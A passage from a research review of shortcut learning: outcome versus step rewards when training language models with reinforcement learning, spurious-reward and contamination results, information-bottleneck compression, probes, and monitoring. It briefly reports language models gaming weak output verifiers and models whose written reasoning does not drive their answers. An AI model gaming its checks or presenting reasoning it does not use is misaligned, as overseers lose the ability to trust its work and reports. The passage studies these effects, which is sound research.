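| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step | 81.1% | 73.4% | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% | 24.4 |
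| Llama-3-8B | Step | 47.8% | 36.8% | 11.0 |

The step-rewarded models did much better under altered rules, although their accuracy under standard rules was at most two points higher. A general improvement in mathematics can hardly explain the gain under altered rules.

Under altered rules, the 7B Qwen model's accuracy fell by more points than the 3B model's, mainly because it started higher. It was still more accurate than the 3B model under those rules. With outcome rewards, it kept 55% of its standard-rule accuracy, while the 3B model kept 56%. Chen and colleagues instead read the larger drop as a sign that bigger models may become better at memorising shortcuts.

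The results also show that the outcome-rewarded models had not lost the causal feature completely. They followed the stated rule and reached the right answer in 22% to 44% of problems. If their representations had contained nothing about the rule, they would almost never have followed it.

### Where the shortcut came from

In this experiment, the shortcut is the model's memory of ordinary mathematics, acquired in pretraining, when it first learned from large amounts of text. The causal feature is the ability to apply a rule stated in the problem. Chen and colleagues put the shortcut's learning cost at about zero, but they define learning cost for a model that starts from random weights, which would first have to learn ordinary arithmetic. The value is near zero only for a model that has already been pretrained, and such a model may also be able to follow a stated rule easily.

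The table has no row for models before reinforcement learning. Without it, we cannot tell whether outcome rewards made the models better or worse at following new rules, or had no effect. For example, a model that scored 43% under altered rules both before and after training would not have collapsed.

Chen and colleagues don't say which problems they used for training, although the theory depends on it. If the models trained on ordinary problems, recalling the standard rules produces valid steps as well as right answers, so a step checker has nothing to penalise and the step-reward theorem does not apply. If they trained on altered problems, recalling the standard rules usually gives a wrong final answer, so the outcome reward already penalises the shortcut and the screening theorem does not apply. Both theorems could apply if the step-rewarded models alone had trained on altered problems,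 but the models being compared would then differ in training data as well as reward.

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5 models for correct final answers on MATH's ordinary training problems. On the full 500 test problems, the 3B model scored 64.2% (321 correct) under standard rules and 36.0% (180) under altered ones, and the 7B model scored 74.8% (374) and 41.2% (206). The later paper's outcome rows imply exactly the same counts for 472 problems, so they may describe the same models. If so, neither model solved any of the 28 removed problems, even under standard rules, which would be surprising for models that solved most of the others.

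The 2025 paper gives scores for the untrained 3B and 7B models under standard rules (62.2% and 68.8%), but not under altered rules. In one of the altered problems it prints, a new rule defines the number of divisors by adding certain terms instead of multiplying them, so 12 has five divisors. The model gave the usual answer, six. In another, a car travels 120 km in two hours and the problem defines speed as time divided by distance. The official answer is 1/60 km/h, although this definition would give hours per kilometre. A model that answers 60 km/h has not followed the instruction, possibly because it treated the definition as a mistake. The test therefore measures whether a model accepts strange definitions as well as how well it reasons from them.

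In the later paper, Chen and colleagues also looked for the rule inside the models by training simple linear classifiers, called probes, on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the data for this test, a symbol such as "+" could stand for another operation, such as multiplication. After outcome training, probes identified the symbol almost perfectly from the first layer, but identified the intended operation at close to chance level in every layer. After step training, accuracy for the operation rose in layers 16 to 24. Each of these results comes from a single run. The chance-level result is hard to reconcile with the 43.6% accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B under altered rules, since a model must represent a rule in some form to follow it.

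### Outcome rewards and changed rules

Other experiments include the missing comparison with the model before reinforcement learning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Under the rules given in the prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A second task was to follow directions through a city, with compass directions in training and relative ones, such as "left", in the test.

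The experiments started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), then continued training with either an outcome reward or more supervised fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | After outcome reward | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
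| Directions in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Directions with pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

In the card game, the stated rule never varied during training, so a model that always counted a king as 10 could earn the same reward as one that read the rule. Although the shortcut and causal feature matched exactly, training with an outcome reward still improved performance under the new rule. This is consistent with the screening theorem, which establishes only that a shortcut solution exists. But the result counts against the stronger claim that outcome rewards lead models to shortcut solutions whenever the two features match.

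However, the gains in the card game were small, and accuracy remained low. Chu and colleagues also let their models revise an answer after a checker responded to it, and allowing more revisions improved results under changed rules. Chen and colleagues don't describe such feedback, which may explain part of the difference.

Later work questions the contrast between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to follow changed instructions. During fine-tuning on the card game and a puzzle game, success under changed instructions rose briefly, then usually fell to near zero. Most models also stopped following the changed instructions, so the fall does not necessarily mean they had lost the skill. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, for a shallow model after one update, reinforcement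 learning always generalises to new prompts, while fine-tuning does so when the new prompts call for solution methods that were common enough in the training data.

Outcome rewards can also make a model worse on unfamiliar problems. In the 2025 paper, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The 7B model gained 7.25 points over the untrained model on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The 3B model gained 2.25 and lost 3.75. One would expect this pattern if training on a narrow set of problems encourages shortcuts, but the losses amount to only two or three problems out of 80.

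### Rewards that carry no information

If a coin toss decides each reward, R is independent of both C and S, so R ⊥ C | S holds exactly. Such random rewards still raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition.

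One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains in Qwen and their absence in Llama, and attributes the results to this contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in LLaMA or OLMo.

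*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, based on training data it describes as uncontaminated. Common training methods use clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model. With random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that training can improve accuracy even when the questions are meaningless too. It reports training an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on random strings of tokens, each with an instruction to solve the maths problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but the result was very different without the instruction. The training had apparently brought out an ability the model already had.

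*Checking the Checkers* regards the question as open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. But the results show that accuracy can change greatly for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. They also make the experiment with altered rules harder to interpret, because if the Qwen models remembered some of the MATH problems, part of their drop in accuracy could come from memorised answers no longer being correct. Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-8B kept only 47% of its standard accuracy under altered rules, a smaller share than either Qwen model.

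### Comparing outcome and step rewards

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which Chen and colleagues cite, provides the best-known evidence for checking steps. It found that a checker trained on individual steps was better at picking a correct solution from 500 candidates than one trained on outcomes. This result doesn't show what a model learns when a step checker provides its reward.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested the effect on training directly. Its reward combined the correctness of the final answer with a score for how well the written steps matched a reference solution. With no weight on the steps, performance on abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of given facts, fell below that of the pretrained model. A weight of 0.2 on the steps restored it. This result supports Chen and colleagues' claim more directly than their own table does, because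 the comparison includes the model before reinforcement learning.

Theoretical results give less reason to think that outcome rewards are inherently inadequate. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. Their theorem assumes that the training data cover the relevant behaviour, so it does not rule out a perfect shortcut, which arises when the data lack cases where the shortcut fails. The theorem suggests that differences between the two kinds of reward often come from the algorithm or the data.

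Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task in which learning to reason depends on the training data. A model is given two chains of linked points and a starting point, and must output the last point of the chain containing the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a network of fixed depth cannot always do this in a single step. They prove that rewarding only the final answer can teach a simple one-layer model to follow the chain point by point, provided that enough training examples start near the end of the chain. The model then also succeeds from starting points further from the end than those in training. If examples that start near the end are too rare, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow.

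A model could also earn the reward on this task by wandering back and forth until it reached the end, but training leads to the direct route, which is both the proper solution and the easier one. This result doesn't contradict the screening theorem, because the theorem assumes an easy shortcut. It does show that rewarding only the final answer need not prevent step-by-step reasoning.

A stricter check of the outcome can also prevent shortcuts. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) compared two training runs that differed only in how strictly a program checked the final output, and found shortcuts only in the run with the weaker check.

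A model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it writes out. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this dependence by cutting the reasoning short at each token and making the model answer from there. They compared the probability of its original answer at each cut with the probability given the full reasoning. If cutting the text makes no difference, the question screens the written reasoning off from the model's answer.

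Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks. The dependence of the model's answers on its written reasoning decreased on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where the written reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to infer the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. These models had learned to reach the answer without using the text. They need not have relied on a shortcut, meaning a feature that fails elsewhere, because a model can also carry out a sound calculation internally.

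This is a problem for the step-reward theorem, which uses Z_t to mean both the written step and the model's internal representation. A checker reads only the text, so it may reward a valid derivation that has no effect on the answer. Yu and colleagues instead added a reward for reasoning that affects the answer and is clear enough for another model to reach the same answer from it. Accuracy matched that of ordinary outcome training, and the answers depended more on the written reasoning. A short period of fine-tuning on good examples before reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning, without any step reward.

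## Do trained networks lose the causal feature?

If compression explains spurious reliance, a network that relies on a shortcut S should have a representation Z that lacks the causal feature C. Researchers can estimate I(X;Z) during training to see whether the network compresses its input at all, train a simple classifier on Z to see whether it can recover C, and change C or S in the input to see whether the output changes. These tests can support different conclusions. For example, a network might compress very little, and a classifier might easily recover the animal's shape from Z, but the network might still output "cow" whenever it detects grass.

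### Two phases of training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that ordinary training compresses the input even though the training objective doesn't include compression. They plotted each layer of a small network during training on the "information plane", a chart with I(X;Z) on one axis and I(Z;Y) on the other. The layers gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a compression phase that took up most of the training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which bases each update on a small sample of the training examples, and argued that compression is why deep networks do well on new data.

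Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that none of these claims holds in general. In their experiments, compression depended mainly on the activation function, which each unit applies to its total input. Networks with tanh units showed a compression phase. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so as the weights grow, more inputs produce nearly the same output. Networks with the more widely used ReLU units showed no compression phase. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it levels off on one side only. Saxe and colleagues also found no evident causal link between compression and performance on new data.

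In an updated version of the paper, Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression phase with updates based on the whole training set, so random sampling can't be its cause. They also gave networks inputs in which one part was relevant to the task and another was not. The hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part during fitting, and the total information about the input could keep rising throughout. A network can therefore lose one feature while I(X;Z) increases. A fall in I(X;Z) also doesn't show which feature the network has lost. In the cow and camel model, a representation that records only the shape and one that records only the background each contain exactly 1 bit about the input.

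### What the estimates measured

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the reported fall in I(X;Z) could not have been real. The original experiment used a deterministic network with tanh units and 4,096 equally likely inputs. In such a network, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same values in a layer. Z therefore identifies the input, so I(X;Z) equals H(X), which is 12 bits, in every layer throughout training. If the inputs are continuous, I(X;Z) is infinite.

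The estimates fell because researchers had divided each unit's range of outputs into bins and recorded only the bin. For a deterministic network, this gives

I(X;Bin(Z)) = H(Bin(Z)),

which is high when the inputs are spread over many bins and low when they crowd into a few. With small enough bins, the estimate stays at 12 bits. With larger bins it falls as training moves inputs of the same class closer together, although Z still distinguishes them. The experiments had measured this clustering.

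Goldfeld and colleagues made compression possible by adding a little random noise to every hidden unit, so that inputs with very similar outputs became hard to tell apart. On handwritten digits, a network without noise made about 50 errors in 10,000, and one with noise of standard deviation 0.1 made 51.

A network with a single noisy tanh unit shows how clustering reduces information. It had to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from 3. If the four inputs are equally likely and each produces a distinct output, the output carries 2 bits about the input. As the weight grew, the outputs for −3 and −1 merged near the lower limit of tanh, reducing the information to 1.5 bits. The output for 1 then merged with them, reducing it to 0.81 bits.

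Goldfeld and colleagues also trained a noisy version of the original network. I(X;Z) first rose and then fell, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported. Penalising the weights to keep the units from reaching their limits removed almost all the compression, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. Test loss started to rise after about 3,200 passes through the training data in the network that compressed, but not in the other. This is a single comparison on a small artificial task, but it shows that a network can generalise well without compressing. A purely linear network also compressed, by projecting its inputs into fewer dimensions, so compression doesn't require activation functions that flatten out.

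The result for deterministic networks is a problem for any theory in which the representation discards C. Goldfeld and colleagues reduced each unit's output in a digit-recognition network to two bins and found that the codes for 10,000 images still had an entropy of about 13.3 bits, the maximum for that many images. Almost every image had its own code in every layer, so the codes contained nearly all the information about any feature of those images. The claim that Z has lost C is almost always false for such a network if taken literally. It has to mean either that a particular kind of classifier cannot extract C from Z, which is a claim about usable information, or that noise in the network hides C.

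### Later measurements of compression

Later studies have not settled whether networks compress. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), one group found compression with ReLU units when the input contained irrelevant information, and another found both phases in a large image classifier. It also cites a review that found the results depend heavily on the choice of estimator. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes many earlier analyses as unreliable, even about whether a compression phase exists. It studies networks whose units take only two values. A layer of ten such units can hold at most 10 bits, so I(X;Z) is finite and can change during training.

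Measuring I(X;Z) is difficult even in small networks with noise. For the network with 12-bit inputs, the theorem of Goldfeld and colleagues requires 4 billion samples to guarantee an average error below about 1.2 bits. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result. Measurement is harder in language models, whose hidden states have far more dimensions. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that direct estimates of mutual information between such states have high variance, so it converts the states into a limited set of codes and relies only on relative comparisons. The choice of codes can affect the result, as the choice of bins did in the earlier experiments.

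*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) nevertheless reports that OLMo2 language models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters go through two phases in pretraining, in which their representations first expand and then compress towards the information bottleneck limit. The same pattern appears whether the calculation weights events by frequency or counts them all equally, although only the weighted version estimates true mutual information. This is evidence that large models can compress during ordinary training, but measuring the compression of a whole representation does not show whether it kept a particular causal feature.

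Some recent work uses "compression" for other quantities. *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) measures two of them in a recurrent network with 500 fixed units and a small trained layer. A representation is compressed in the first sense if it reveals little about the settings of the network that produced it, and this compression was half complete after about 8 passes through the data. A representation is compressed in the second sense if it predicts its own future better than the individual units do. This second measure fell at first, then rose, completing half of the rise by about pass 40, but only when the network had a real pattern to learn. Neither measure is I(X;Z), so these results don't confirm or contradict the phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported.

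Some theory supports a link between compression and performance. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves a bound on generalisation error that is tighter when the representation and the function that computes it are simpler. Such bounds apply to new examples from the training distribution, where a shortcut still works.

### Recovering the causal feature from the representation

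*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) directly tests whether networks that rely on a shortcut still represent the causal feature. One of its data sets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the standard training set, bird and background match in about 95% of the pictures. The usual measure of performance is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network classifies worst.

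Researchers trained networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the same birds against plain grey.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% match | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
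| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any mismatched pictures did badly when the background was misleading, but it was right 94% of the time when there was no background, so it had not lost the information about the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's scores for a picture were roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. For example, if the background adds 3 points to the score for the type of bird that usually goes with it, and the bird adds 2 points to the score for its own type, the network will get every mismatched picture wrong but will still identify the bird correctly when there is no background.

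These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from random weights on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

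When the two halves always matched in training, the networks classified images by the top half, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on the output of the last convolutional layer, using images in which every combination was equally common. The regression identified the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the cars and trucks. When 1% of the networks' training images were mismatched, the regression was almost as accurate in all three tasks as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

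A shortcut that always matches the causal feature C screens C off from the label. If screening off were enough to make the representation lose C, it should have done so in all three tasks. The representation kept C in two of them and lost it only in the task where the two halves differed most in difficulty. How hard the causal feature is to learn may therefore explain why networks sometimes fail to learn it, but screening off alone does not.

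### Retraining the last layer

If the representation still contains the causal feature, a new last layer should be able to use it. In a method they called deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced only its last layer. They fitted the new layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which all groups were equally common.

They tested the method on Waterbirds and three other data sets. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the shortcut is to predict "contradiction" from words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group.

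| Data set | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut helps. The worst-group results were close to those of the best existing method, which uses group labels while training the whole network.

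The Waterbirds result implies a lower limit on how much information the representation contains about the bird. When all four combinations of bird and background are equally common, the background leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the type of bird. A classifier that reads Z and is right at least 92.9% of the time in every group leaves at most h(0.929) = 0.37 bits, so I(Z;C|S) is at least 0.63 bits on such data. Chen and colleagues prove only that a representation with I(Z;C|S) = 0 exists, so this limit does not contradict their theorem. The Waterbirds result does show that a network can rely heavily on a shortcut without having such a representation.

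### Limits of last-layer retraining

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. The new last layer may still give weight to the shortcut because the representation contains it as well as the causal feature.

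Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer only partly reduces reliance on texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to go by texture when it conflicts with shape, for example when a picture shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. An ordinary network followed the shape in 21.4% of such conflicts. Retraining its last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%, so the earlier layers matter too.

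In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) retrained the last layer of the language models BERT and RoBERTa, with mixed results. On CivilComments, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. On MultiNLI, it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points, and worst-group accuracy fell sharply. They suggest that a new last layer cannot reweight grammatical patterns that are spread across three labels.

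But Kirichenko and colleagues had improved worst-group accuracy on the same data set, also with BERT. They balanced held-out data for one known shortcut, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava built groups for several shortcuts from the training set and combined them. The source of the data may explain part of the difference, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data works much better than reused training data. A failed retraining is therefore weak evidence that the causal feature is missing.

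### What probes can and cannot show

The new last layer is a probe, and a successful probe shows that a feature is present but not that the network uses it. In the stacked images, a probe could read the 7s and 9s from networks whose answers depended only on the top digit.

Conversely, a linear probe can miss the causal feature when it is present. In the small data set of Shah and colleagues, one feature determined the label, but linear rules could use it only after it was squared. A representation could contain the causal feature in a similar form, which a linear probe would miss but one more layer could recover. This is one possible reason the probes of Chen and colleagues did not find a rule that their model often followed.

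A more powerful probe would find more features, but its results would be weaker evidence of what the network had learned. The digit-recognition network of Goldfeld and colleagues gave almost every image its own code, so a probe that could memorise codes would recover any feature of its training images, whether or not the network had learned anything about it. Probe results are therefore most useful when researchers specify the type of probe, test it on new examples, and compare it with a suitable baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues report such a baseline for the stacked images.

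### Testing what the output depends on

Measuring accuracy separately for each group gives some evidence of whether a network's answers depend on the causal feature, without access to the network's internals. If a network's answers on Waterbirds depended only on the background, it would answer "water bird" equally often for both types of bird on a given background. Its accuracies for the two types would then add up to 100%, so at least one would be 50% or lower. The ordinary network's worst-group accuracy was 74.9%, so its answers must have depended on the bird as well as the background. A worst-group accuracy below 50%, such as the 46.9% on CelebA, does not show whether the answers depended on the causal feature.

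A more direct test is to change one feature and leave the others alone. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this test for text. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and writes code to check any example for each one. Statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the training data. For each selected pattern, GPT-4o edits examples to remove it without changing the correct label, and another model checks that the label is still correct. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern if the edits lower its average probability for the associated label by a statistically significant amount that exceeds a set threshold.

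Ten patterns found in MultiNLI each predicted a label. In each of three training runs, BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it was strongly associated with "contradiction" (odds ratio 10). Even a strong correlation in the training data therefore does not show that a model uses it.

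In film reviews, words such as "wonderful" also predict the label, but the test found no reliance on any of the 13 word patterns it could check in two data sets. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. If an editor removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive, other words still convey the praise. The test therefore matches the definition of spurious reliance, in which the shortcut changes while the causal feature stays fixed.

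However, the edits are imperfect interventions. When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. An edit can also change the length or style of a sentence. When an example contained several patterns, the editor removed them together. They therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit on the effect of each pattern alone. The method can find only patterns that a short piece of code can describe, so it would miss a shortcut such as writing style. It also doesn't measure reliance on the causal feature, which would require edits that change the meaning but keep the surface patterns.

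Researchers can also intervene on the representation. Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in Z from which a linear probe could decode the shortcuts. For BERT on MultiNLI, this lowered ordinary accuracy by about 15 points and did not make the model more robust. The erased directions may also have carried information the model legitimately needed. If so, a drop in accuracy after erasing a feature doesn't by itself show that the model relied on that feature.

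### Monitoring shortcuts with mutual information

All these tests require someone to suspect a particular shortcut or to have data in which it fails. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, looked for a warning sign that requires neither. They reasoned that a shortcut lets a network compress its input more, so I(X;Z) should fall when the network starts using one. Mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data, so they used the theory of infinitely wide networks to calculate an upper bound on I(X;Z) for such networks.

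In their main experiment, Adnan and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and every even digit in the training set had a small white patch in one corner. I(X;Z) rose at first and then fell sharply. The loss on test images without patches started to rise at about the same time. Training on digits without patches did not produce this pattern. They then varied the share of even digits with a patch from 50% to 100%, and I(X;Z) settled at a lower value when the patch was more reliable. It also settled lower on face photographs in which hair colour predicted gender than on photographs without this correlation.

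The experiments compare data with and without a shortcut and vary its strength, but they do not include a valid feature that is equally easy to learn. If the task had been to detect the patch, the training images and labels would have been the same, because all the even digits and no others had patches. Training would have gone the same way, and I(X;Z) would have fallen just as sharply, even though the network would have learned the right feature. The fall therefore suggests that the network has learned an easy way to predict the label, but the training data cannot be used to tell whether that way is a shortcut.

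The sign is also weaker for imperfect shortcuts, which Adnan and colleagues say are common in real data. When only some of the even digits had a patch, I(X;Z) fell much less. A user without a shortcut-free version of the data for comparison might not notice anything unusual.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CGRL*, propose fluctuation in I(Z;Y) during training as a different warning sign. They studied Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to predict each paper's topic. When training and test papers came from the same distribution, I(Z;Y) rose and then stayed steady. When they trained on papers with many links and used papers with few links as the shifted data, I(Z;Y) fluctuated throughout training, both in a standard model and in one designed to avoid spurious correlations. Lu and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to unstable correlations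 that the models learn from their environment.

The comparison controls for the data set and the type of model, but it does not add or remove a known shortcut. Splitting papers by their number of links also changes how much information each paper receives from its neighbours, which could affect I(Z;Y) even if the models used no shortcut. A steady I(Z;Y) would not rule out a shortcut either, because a representation that records only the background can contain just as much information about the label after the correlation reverses, even though the classifier is then usually wrong.
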